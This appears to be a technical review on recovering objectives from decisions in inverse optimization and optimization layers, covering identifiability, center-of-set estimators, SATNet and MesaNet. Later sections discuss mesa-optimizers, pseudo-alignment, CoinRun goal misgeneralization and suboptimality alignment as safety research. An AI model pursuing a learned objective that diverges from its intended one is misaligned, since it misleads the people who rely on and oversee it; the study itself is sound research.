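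A designer who can set the limits can choose each new problem to split the remaining range in the middle. After the three-unit day, w₂/w₁ lies between ½ and 1. Replacing the three-unit limit with 4x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 12 makes (3, 0) the best decision for ratios below ¾ and (1.2, 2.4) the best for ratios above it. The true weights lead to (3, 0), so the ratio must lie between ½ and ¾, an angle of 10.3 degrees. If every problem halves the angle, seven problems reduce it from 36.9 degrees to 0.3.

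*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) applies the same idea to planners. The learner chooses an environment's dynamics, and an agent with a fixed, unknown reward for each state then acts optimally in it. Two reward functions lead to the same behavior in every environment the learner could choose exactly when they differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The learner can therefore set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1.

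The learner first finds the best and worst states by knockout. It pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in its state or switch to the other one, and the agent's choice shows which state is better. Each round halves the number of candidates. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 0.7. The learner can search for the indifference point of every state at once, halving the range of possible α values for each state with every new environment. With d states and a precision of ε, the number of environments needed grows in proportion to log(d/ε). For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 are enough.

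Real designers can rarely connect any state to any other. For a learner that must choose from a fixed menu of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule, which picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of rewards, however uninformative the agent's behavior there turns out to be. The rule needs at most n ln(V/ε) environments to come within ε of what the best strategy can guarantee with n, where V is the initial volume. If V is 1,000 times ε, the bound is about 7n. Finding the greedy choice exactly is usually impractical, so they approximate it by sampling environments and rewards.

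This guarantee depends on the menu. For example, a menu that offers only changes in the machine hours would not narrow the cone in the two-activity problem.

Amin and Singh tested their approach on 10×10 mazes whose walls the experimenter could place. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With only one maze, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best of many combinations of maze and fitting rule. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person acts in the same environment as the learner and can try to resolve its uncertainty. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the reward remains unidentified in this setting too, because there is only one task.

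### Supervising the objective directly

When true costs are available, a designer can add a prediction loss to the decision loss:

L = regret + μ‖ĉ − c‖².

Among the predictions with zero regret, any μ > 0 favors the true costs. If the network cannot predict the costs exactly, this leads to some regret under the training constraints. In the hardest grid task of Lee and colleagues, fitting the costs directly gave the higher regret in the training direction but the lower regret in the new direction.

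Imitation data rarely include costs, as Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) note in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*. A designer may still be able to get a few labels, and a few are enough if they measure what the decisions do not determine. In the heating example, the decisions determine the difference between the two ideals but not their sum. If the household reports that it would ideally use five hours in total, the ideals must be (3, 2).

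A label at a poorly chosen point adds much less information. In the two-activity example, learning that (2, 2) is worth 10 gives w₁ + w₂ = 5, which fixes the scale of the weights but leaves their ratio anywhere between ½ and 2. Also learning that (3, 0) is worth 9 gives w₁ = 3 and therefore w₂ = 2.

Asking people about their preferences also provides information about the weights. Someone who would rather have one more unit of the first activity than one more of the second reveals that w₁ ≥ w₂, as the three-unit day does. Someone who would be equally happy with one more unit of the first or 1.5 more units of the second reveals the exact ratio.

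But people may describe their priorities inaccurately, and their decisions provide a partial check. Suppose a manager says the weights are (3, 1). Those weights lie outside the cone at (2, 2) and would have led to (3, 0), so either the manager's answer is wrong or something else influenced the decision. Stated weights of (2, 3) would also be wrong, but they would pass this check.

### Restricting the family of objectives

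A designer can narrow the set of possible objectives without new data by fixing some weights, requiring weights to be nonnegative, or assuming that a cost matrix is diagonal. A correct restriction rules out wrong objectives just as evidence would, but an incorrect one can make a wrong objective look identified.

The true ideals of the household in the heating example are (3, 2), which total five hours. Suppose an analyst assumes that they total four. Together with the decision (1.5, 0.5), this assumption leaves only one possible pair of ideals, (2.5, 1.5). Both numbers are wrong, but the pair perfectly fits that decision and every further observation with a budget of up to four hours.

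More varied data can expose a wrong restriction if no objective in the restricted family fits all of it. In the other example, an analyst who assumes that both activities are worth the same can explain the decision (2, 2). But under the limit 4x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 12, equal weights would lead to (1.2, 2.4), while the decision-maker chooses (3, 0). Noise can also leave a family with no exact fit, so the analyst has to rule out noise before blaming the restriction.

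Recomputing the range without the restriction is also useful. Without the four-hour assumption, the household's ideal total can be any number of hours from two upward. The answer about the total therefore came entirely from the assumption, and the analyst needs separate evidence for that assumption. Kalouptsidi and colleagues, for example, used resale prices to test a restriction on the costs of farmland.

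### Choosing the center of the set

A designer who still has to give the layer a single objective can choose one near the middle of the consistent set. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, prove what this can guarantee. For a linear objective, the argument is short. Let w be the true weights, ŵ the layer's weights and δ the angle between them, and let d be the best decision minus the layer's decision. The regret is w·d. Since the layer's decision is optimal under ŵ, we also know that ŵ·d ≤ 0. If w has length 1 and no two feasible decisions are more than a distance of 1 apart, w·d is largest when d points along the part of w that is perpendicular to ŵ. This gives

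regret ≤ sin δ, for δ below 90 degrees.

At larger angles, the regret can reach its maximum of 1.

The safest single choice is therefore the direction that minimizes the largest angle to any fitting objective. This direction is the circumcenter of the set, and that largest angle, α, is the uncertainty angle. A layer that uses the circumcenter has a regret of at most sin α in any new problem. Besbes and colleagues also show that for every α there is a consistent set for which no rule has a better guarantee.

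In the two-activity example, the circumcenter is (1, 1) and α is 18.4 degrees, so the bound is 0.32. For weights at the edge of the cone, the largest angle is 36.9 degrees and the bound is 0.6.

This advantage disappears under the three-unit limit. The weights (1, 1) give (3, 0) and (0, 3) the same value, so the layer's output depends on how the solver breaks ties. If the solver returns (0, 3) and the true weights are close to (3.33, 1.67), the regret is close to 5, the worst-case disagreement from before. The bound allows this because weights of length 3.73 and a feasible set 4.24 across raise it from 0.32 to 5.

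Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues propose the incenter instead, the direction farthest from the boundary of the set. To find it, they solve

minimize ‖ŵ‖, subject to ŵ·(x̄ − x) ≥ ‖x̄ − x‖,

for every alternative x to each recorded decision x̄. This resembles the maximum-margin problem that describes training with a logistic loss, except that the required margin grows with the distance between the two decisions.

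With two activities, the incenter and the circumcenter are the same direction, but with three or more they can differ. Suppose a slice through a narrow cone is a right triangle with sides of 6, 8 and 10 degrees. The circumcenter is practically on the boundary, at the middle of the longest side, and about 5 degrees from the farthest corner. The incenter is about 2 degrees from every side and 6.3 degrees from the farthest corner. The regret bound is 0.11 for the incenter and 0.09 for the circumcenter.

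The incenter continues to fit if the recorded decisions shift slightly, because each side of the cone comes from one of those decisions and the incenter is far from all the sides. It is also easier to compute than the circumcenter, which is NP-hard to find in general. When each problem has a manageable number of possible decisions, the incenter can be found by solving a convex program.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compared the incenter and circumcenter in a simulation with six yes-or-no choices, four constraints and ten random true cost vectors. They trained on up to 100 decisions and tested on 100 new problems. The incenter was clearly closer to the true costs than the circumcenter and produced better decisions. Computing all the incenter results took 98 seconds, compared with 1,323 seconds for the circumcenter. Two versions based on ellipsoidal cones were about as accurate as the incenter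 but took 915 and 1,345 seconds. These results are consistent with the circumcenter's guarantee, which concerns the worst case, because the experiment measured average performance on random costs.

With noisy decisions, there may be no single objective that fits all the records, and then the circumcenter is undefined. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues relax the incenter's constraints into a training loss,

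L = max over feasible x of [ŵ·x − ŵ·x̄ + ‖x̄ − x‖],

and add a penalty on the length of ŵ. Without the distance term, this is the self-contrastive loss. Without the penalty, long enough weights get around the margin requirement, as they do with SPO+, so the preference for the center needs both. In a test with noisy costs, this loss and its ellipsoidal version outperformed three alternatives.

Being on the boundary also matters when the layer keeps learning in deployment and receives the expert's decision after making its own. Besbes and colleagues show that always using the current circumcenter can make regret grow in proportion to the number of problems. If the circumcenter is on the boundary, the layer can choose wrongly on a problem where the expert's answer removes only a sliver of the set. They avoid this by enclosing the set in an ellipsoidal cone and using the cone's center, which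 lies in its interior. Each mistake then either adds little regret or rules out a substantial part of the cone. Over T problems, total regret grows only like log T, compared with √T for the best earlier method. This result requires an expert who never makes mistakes.

### Choosing a cautious decision

The layer can choose a decision without committing to one objective. Under the three-unit limit, it could output (1.5, 1.5), whose worst-case regret of 2.5 is half that of (3, 0) or (0, 3). Under the true weights, its objective value is 1.5 worse than that of (3, 0). This compromise also requires divisible activities, so it is unavailable if the only options are three units of one activity or three of the other.

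Lazzati and Metelli (2025) generalize this approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The designer specifies the task the reward is needed for and a loss for each possible answer, then chooses the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit the data. They call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for that task. The same data have an uninformativeness of 2.5 for the divisible activities and 5 for the indivisible ones.

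The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences, m and M, across all rewards that fit the data, and returns the midpoint, (m + M)/2. The largest possible error is then (M − m)/2.

In a small example, an agent drove along a three-lane road and passed balls, squares and triangles, whose values to a person the learner did not know. The learner had one demonstration and five comparisons. Under the rewards that fit this data, the difference between two driving policies ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary fitting reward could have given an error of up to 1.64. The true difference was 0.39.

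That improvement comes only from choosing the middle of an interval. The interval contains zero, so the six pieces of feedback do not show which policy the person prefers. The 0.82 is probably the more useful output, because it indicates that the designer should collect more feedback.

An objective chosen for caution is also poor evidence about the expert. Lazzati and Metelli note that when the task is to output a reward, the most robust one need not fit the data. If a layer is built to limit its worst-case regret, its inner objective reflects the designer's caution and should not be read as the expert's preferences.

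### Reporting the set and comparing seeds

An analyst who wants to describe an objective rather than act on it can report the whole set. In pooled inverse optimization, Ahmadi and colleagues treat the weights the solver returns as no more valid than any others in the cone. With many weights, a full description of the cone is hard to read, so it is more useful to report the smallest and largest values of the quantities that matter, such as the ratio of two weights.

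For a deep network that computes its objectives, even these ranges may be infeasible to find. The usual substitute is to train several copies with different random seeds and compare them, as described earlier.

Agreement between the copies can be weaker evidence than it looks, because copies trained from different seeds still share an architecture, loss, optimizer and scale of starting weights, so they are not independent random draws from the set. If ten weight vectors were drawn that way from the whole cone in the two-activity example, the chance that all ten ranked the activities in the same order would be 1 in 512. With a logistic loss, for example, longer training makes the copies agree more closely without any new evidence from the data.

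The check is stronger if it varies the loss, optimizer, smoothing and starting scale as well as the seed. A better approach is to search for disagreement by training a second copy to fit the data while making its decision in the new problem as different as possible. If the second copy fits the data and decides differently, the decision is not identified, but a failed search could mean either that the decision is identified or that the search was not good enough.

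Several copies can also be combined by averaging the objective weights they produce for a given context. The objectives that fit one decision of a linear layer form a convex cone, so if every copy fits the decision, the average does too, and it is often more central. Babier and colleagues used a related idea to plan radiation therapy, feeding dose predictions from several models into one inverse problem. The resulting plan had better clinical trade-offs than those from the baseline methods. However, combining the copies hides their disagreement, which a reviewer needs to see.

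### When to accept a claim of recovery

The same data can support one claim about an objective but not another. The table shows this for the two-activity example, first using only the decision (2, 2), then adding the decision (3, 0) under the three-unit limit.

| Claim | Only (2, 2) | With the three-unit day |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are (3, 2), up to scale | Reject | Reject |
| The first activity is worth at least as much as the second | Reject | Accept |
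| The best decision is (3, 0) if 4x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 12 | Reject | Reject |
| The best decision is (1.5, 1.5) if both machines have 4.5 hours | Accept | Accept |

"Reject" here means that the data do not establish the claim. The first three claims are all true.

A reviewer can reasonably accept a claim about a learned objective if it meets these conditions:

- **Assumptions.** The analyst has stated the constraints, dynamics, horizon and family of objectives, and which differences count as harmless.
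- **Fit.** The layer reproduces the training decisions when the solver runs to completion, and it does so without relying on ties.
- **Range.** The claim holds for every objective in the consistent set, or a careful search has found no exception.
- **Restrictions.** The claim survives the removal of any restriction that has no independent support.
- **Prediction.** The layer has correctly predicted decisions in new problems about which the fitting objectives disagreed.
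- **Known cases.** The same procedure recovers the relevant property when the analyst generates the training decisions from known objectives.

Low training loss, accuracy on similar contexts and agreement between seeds do not meet the range condition, even together. A good score on a goodness-of-fit metric, such as the one Babier and colleagues propose, does not meet it either, because the metric measures how well an objective explains the decisions, not how many other objectives explain them equally well.

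The last condition is often the easiest to check, and the analyst should choose known objectives that differ in the property at issue. In the two-activity example, the weights (3, 2) and (2, 3) both generate the decision (2, 2), so a procedure given only this decision cannot recover the right ranking in both cases. A reviewer can therefore reject a claim about the ranking without looking at the learned weights. Once the data include the three-unit day, the two objectives generate different decisions, and the analyst can test whether the procedure recovers the right ranking.

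## Whether a network's objective is the one written in its layer

The discussion so far has mostly treated the layer's objective as the whole network's objective. That is reasonable when the layer's inputs have fixed meanings and its output is the final decision. In a larger network, other layers prepare the problem and process the solution, which can change what the layer's objective means.

Suppose the layer in the two-activity example has the weights (2, 3), and the next layer swaps its two outputs. With six hours on both machines, the network outputs the correct decision, (2, 2). Under the three-unit limit, the layer outputs (0, 3) and the network outputs (3, 0), which is the best decision under the true weights (3, 2). An analyst who read only the layer would conclude that the network gives the second activity more weight, but the network's outputs match a higher weight on the first.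 The swap causes errors only when the constraints are not symmetric in the two activities. Under the limit 4x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 12, the layer outputs (1.2, 2.4), which the swap turns into (2.4, 1.2), and this breaks the limit.

### Optimizers that training produces

Training can also produce an optimizer that nobody designed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for ways to do so. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is called the mesa-objective. In an optimization layer, engineers supply the search and only the objective is learned,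 but that objective can go wrong in the same way as a mesa-objective.

A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not beyond it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, an agent whose objective is to reach red things would go to the chair instead of the door.

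"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that when the training data cannot distinguish between many objectives, most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned, because there are many wrong objectives and few right ones. This argument relies on the number of objectives and does not establish how often training reaches each one. The paper adds that some wrong objectives will usually be simpler than the right one, but this supports the argument only if training favors simplicity in the relevant sense.

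More informative data may not help if training scores only behavior. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent receives its reward when the lamp comes on. The timing shows that the reward depends on the lamp, so the data distinguish maximizing lamplight from maximizing button presses. But an agent with either objective presses the button as often as it can, so training on behavior does not favor either objective.

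The best-known experiment on this problem used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents kept their skill at the game but used it for the wrong goal. The result is good evidence that behavior can generalize this way, but weaker evidence about mesa-objectives, since an agent that had only learned to keep moving right would have done the same without any internal search.

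Comparing the two objectives also faces a conceptual objection. *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* points out that the training objective scores whole networks, while a mesa-objective scores candidates inside one network, so it is unclear what agreement between them would mean. A commenter suggests giving each final output the highest score of any internal candidate that leads to it, then comparing these scores with the ones that training gave to outputs. In the swapped example, the final decision (3, 0) comes from the layer's (0, 3), which scores 9 under the weights (2, 3). The true weights also give (3, 0) a score of 9, and the two agree on every other decision too. This method works here because the analyst knows exactly what happens after the layer.

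### The case for building an optimizer in

Some AI safety researchers see deliberate use of optimization layers as a partial remedy. They argue that the main reason to expect mesa-optimizers is that searching for a good decision at run time improves performance on varied tasks. If that is true, engineers have a reason to build the search in themselves, which lets people see where it happens and what it optimizes. Learning another optimizer would also improve a network less if it already contained a good one. But if the built-in optimizer makes the network perform worse than a general-purpose one, training still favors a hidden optimizer, and competitors have a reason to leave the layer out.

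Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of this pressure. Suppose a task has N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. It can spend f(x) of them on giving the network the ability to perform x bits of search at run time, and it divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

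(P − f(x))/N + x.

When N is large, tuning the network for each situation separately achieves little, so learning search is worthwhile. Adding a built-in solver that contributes h bits raises the total by h but doesn't change the x that maximizes it, so in this model the solver does not reduce the pressure to learn search. The solver reduces that pressure only if there is a limit to how much search is useful and the solver comes close to it.

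An exact solver reaches that limit for the problem it receives, since no further search can improve on the best decision. But another part of the network sets that problem, and search could be useful there too. As in decision-focused learning, a flexible upstream network can make the solver return any corner of the feasible set by choosing the right objective weights. If the upstream network has already computed a decision, the weights describe that decision rather than the reasons for it.

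When the optimizer is built in, engineers can train the objective directly, for example by training a model to predict reward and having a planner maximize the prediction. In the lamp example, such a model would have to predict when the reward arrives, which favors the lamp over the button. Hubinger and colleagues caution that the training data still do not fully determine the model's predictions on other inputs. A reward model trained only on red doors could still assign the reward to redness.

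Suppose an upstream network converts a picture of a maze into a map of rewards, and a planning layer finds the best route on that map. The planning rule is the same whether the network has learned to value doors or redness, so reading the layer doesn't show which one it learned. If the network has mistakenly learned to value redness, that would be easier to find in the reward map. Given a picture with a blue door and a red chair, the network would produce a map with the reward on one or the other.

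### The same least-squares layer in different coordinates

Even when a layer's objective is simple, its numbers may have no meaning on their own. Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, convert each token of the input (a word or part of one) into vectors called a key, a value and a query. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, designed an optimization layer, the mesa-layer, that uses these vectors for a regression. At each token, it finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

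½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ½r‖Φ‖²,

and outputs Φq. The keys kᵢ and values vᵢ of the tokens so far serve as training examples, and the current query q is the test input. The second term is a ridge penalty, which keeps Φ small. Its strength r is the only learned parameter that belongs to this objective alone. Everything else comes from the learned matrices that produce the keys, values and queries, and from the layers before them.

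If the columns of K are the keys and those of V are the values, the output is

Φq = VKᵀ(KKᵀ + rI)⁻¹q.

Now let the network multiply every key and query by the same invertible matrix A, so that K becomes AK and q becomes Aq. After some cancellation, the output is

VKᵀ(KKᵀ + r(AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹q.

Without the ridge penalty, r is zero and A cancels, so every invertible A gives the same prediction as long as the keys span the whole space. With the penalty, the prediction is the same for all data only if AᵀA = I, meaning A is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection).

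For example, suppose two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 3 and 2, and A doubles the first coordinate.

| Keys | Query | Ridge penalty on each coordinate | Φ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0, 0 | (3, 2) | 5 |
| (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 0, 0 | (1.5, 2) | 5 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | (1.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 1, 1 | (1.2, 1) | 3.4 |
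| (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 4, 1 | (0.75, 1) | 2.5 |

The first two rows have different Φ but the same prediction. With a penalty of 1 on both coordinates, doubling the first one raises the prediction from 2.5 to 3.4, because a longer key needs a smaller coefficient, which reduces the penalty.

In the last row, a penalty of 4 on the first coordinate restores the original prediction. This matters for a later version of the layer, which learns a separate penalty for each coordinate. The layer in the last row has a larger penalty on the first coordinate than on the second, but it makes the same predictions as a layer with equal penalties, so the larger penalty doesn't show that the layer relies less on the first coordinate. Comparing the penalties is meaningful only if something else in the network fixes the scale of the keys.

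Later layers create a similar ambiguity in the values. If the network multiplies one component of every value by 10 and the next layer divides the corresponding output by 10, errors in that component count 100 times as much in the optimization layer's objective. But the optimization layer fits each component separately, so the network's output does not change, with or without the ridge penalty.

Unlike the weights (3, 2) and (2, 3), these alternatives behave identically even on new inputs, so they are different descriptions of one network. An analyst can avoid reading meaning into the choice of description by using quantities that are the same in all of them. If Λ is the diagonal matrix of penalties, kᵢᵀΛ⁻¹kⱼ and kᵢᵀΛ⁻¹q are the similarities between tokens that the layer uses. Together with the values, they determine the prediction. For the first key, kᵀΛ⁻¹k is 1 in both the third and the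 last row of the table.

### Inner objectives in trained transformers

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues designed the mesa-layer partly to test whether ordinary transformers learn a similar computation. They trained transformers to predict the next observation from simulated physical systems. A single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the usual mechanism, learned to perform almost exactly one step of gradient descent on squared prediction error. The evidence for deeper transformers is less direct. Their errors closely matched those of a proposed multi-step algorithm, and linear decoders could extract quantities that the algorithm would compute. These results support the claim that deeper transformers use this algorithm, but they don't prove it, because a different computation might produce the same results.

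In the deeper transformers, the first attention layer copied each observation into the next token, which gave later layers pairs of inputs and targets to learn from. There is a definite inner objective only after this step, because squared error is undefined until each input is paired with a target.

That choice caused errors on a new task. The trained transformers received a regression problem as a sequence of inputs and answers, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and had to predict the answer for a final input. They had learned to pair every token with the next one. With n examples, this gives the n correct pairs from xᵢ to yᵢ, but also n − 1 false pairs from yᵢ to xᵢ₊₁. As examples were added, the error rose at first and then fell, but it stayed higher than that of proper regression. An ordinary least-squares model that used the same overlapping pairs had a similar error curve, which supports the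 explanation that the false pairs caused the errors.

This gives better evidence than CoinRun does about what went wrong inside the network, though in a much smaller system. An analyst who said the network minimized squared prediction error would have been right in both tasks. The mistake was in the pairs, which an earlier layer had put together.

In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built the mesa-layer into language models with up to a billion parameters. The layer computes its output at every token with a standard solver, the conjugate gradient method. They note that training determines the objectives, while the optimizers are part of the design. Each model has many objectives, because each attention head in each layer solves its own regression, with new data at every token. Ordinary neural network layers process the results in between. In almost every layer, the regression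 became harder to solve for one or two heads as the text grew longer, and stayed easy for the others. Knowing that every head minimizes squared error is therefore little help in predicting what the whole model will write.

MesaNet is more useful as a test of whether built-in optimization reduces performance. At a billion parameters, it matched a comparable transformer in average accuracy at predicting text. It scored 45.0% against the transformer's 45.5% on reasoning tasks that need long-range context, and 10.1% against 7.0% on unscrambling words from examples. But on tasks that require recalling information from earlier in the text, it scored 41.8% against 52.3%. It also needs more computation than other models with a fixed-size memory. The performance condition in the case for built-in optimizers therefore holds for some tasks but not all. Even where MesaNet matches a transformer, the rest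 of the network may still have learned a search of its own.

### Reading rules out of SATNet

The objective should be easier to read in a logic layer, because people can write down the correct rules. *SATNet* (2019) introduced a layer that receives the values of some yes-or-no variables and fills in the others to satisfy as many learned logical clauses as possible. In Sudoku, each variable records whether a certain cell contains a certain digit. SATNet solved 98.3% of unseen 9×9 puzzles without receiving the rules. With an image classifier in front of the layer, it also appeared to learn the game from pictures of digits, and solved 63.2% of the puzzles given as pictures.

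Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the training loss for the picture version also covered the cells that were already filled in, which gave the classifier the correct digit for each picture. When they removed these labels, accuracy fell to 0% on both training and test puzzles. Even with the labels, eight of ten training runs failed completely. Although the layer could learn Sudoku, it failed to train the classifier to assign consistent meanings to the layer's variables.

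Their simpler test problem shows why the layer's rules depend on those meanings. Given a picture of a digit, a classifier switches on one of ten variables, and the layer must switch on the matching one of ten output variables. Any one-to-one assignment of digits to the classifier's variables works if the layer learns the rule that undoes it, so there are 10! = 3,628,800 equally good combinations. A rule such as "if variable 4 is on, switch on output 7" can't be interpreted until the analyst knows which pictures switch on variable 4.

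Later methods learned visual Sudoku without leaked labels. In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) trained the network to group similar pictures before it learned the puzzles. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) used no solver layer and completed 93.5% of boards correctly. Good results on this task therefore don't require a readable objective.

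The obvious way to read SATNet's rules, rounding the matrix S that stores them, fails even when the variables have known meanings. S would contain only 1, −1 and 0 if each row represented a clause. In *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained the layer on 4×4 Sudoku until it solved 99.89% of test puzzles, then rounded S to these three numbers. They tried every possible rounding threshold, and none produced rules that solved any test puzzle. When they put the correct human-written rules into S, the layer solved only 53.95% of test puzzles.

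The solver uses S only through the product C = SᵀS, which has one number for each pair of variables. A negative number favors equal values for the two variables, and a positive one favors different values. Rotating S changes its entries but not C, much as rotating the keys and queries left the least-squares prediction unchanged. This is probably part of why rounding S failed.

Li and colleagues therefore converted C into logical rules. An exact solver using these rules solved every 4×4 test puzzle, and the researchers verified that the rules agree with the human-written ones on all 4×4 puzzles with a unique solution. This is about as strong as a claim about a learned objective can be, because it covers a complete class of problems, including ones not in the training data.

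The method did not scale to 9×9 puzzles. The extracted rules had hundreds of thousands of clauses, and after hours of computation the solvers had neither verified them nor found a counterexample. In a stricter test than the original one, the layer solved 88.3% of the puzzles. Whenever it failed, the correct solution scored higher under the extracted rules than the layer's answer. The failures therefore came from the layer's approximate solver, which did not always return the answer the layer's objective favored.

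A better solver would improve SATNet's decisions but make the heating layer's worse. In the heating example with an unfinished solver, the layer learned an ideal of four hours when the right answer was two, but it still made good decisions because the search stopped early. Hubinger and colleagues call this suboptimality alignment, good behavior that depends on a flaw in the search.

### How much an explicit layer helps

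Few tasks allow anyone to test every input, which makes it hard to rely on the view that only behavior matters. On this view, if two networks give the same output for every input, differences between their layers cannot affect anyone who uses them. The interchangeable keys and values support this view, and so do the 4×4 puzzles, where testing the rules' answers on every puzzle was enough. But the CoinRun agents would have passed any test with the coin at the end of the level, so testers had to think of the right change to include.

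A second view is that, with an explicit layer, an analyst who knows the constraints and what the variables mean can compute which objectives fit the data and how much those objectives would disagree under a new constraint. The two-activity example and the 4×4 Sudoku rules are good evidence for this, but both are small. The failed attempt to verify the 9×9 rules suggests that the calculation can become impractical well before a layer reaches the size of a language model. For a network like MesaNet, the difficulty is also conceptual, because nobody has a list of correct objectives for its heads.

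Others worry that an explicit layer gives false comfort. Visual SATNet partly supports this worry, because people credited the network with an ability that came from leaked labels. But their mistake was about how the network had learned, not about whether it had another objective outside its layer. The examples in which other layers change the meaning of the objective are stronger support, but they show only that this can happen, not how often training produces it.

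Researchers could test this more directly by training a CoinRun agent with a built-in planner and an explicit reward map, always with the coin at the end of the level. They could then move the coin and read the map before the agent acts. If the map still put the reward at the end of the level and the agent went there, reading the map would have revealed the problem in advance. If the map put the reward on the coin and the agent still ran past it, something outside the map would be guiding its behavior. The researchers could also move the reward on the map by hand. If the agent ignored the change, it would not be using the objective written in its layer.
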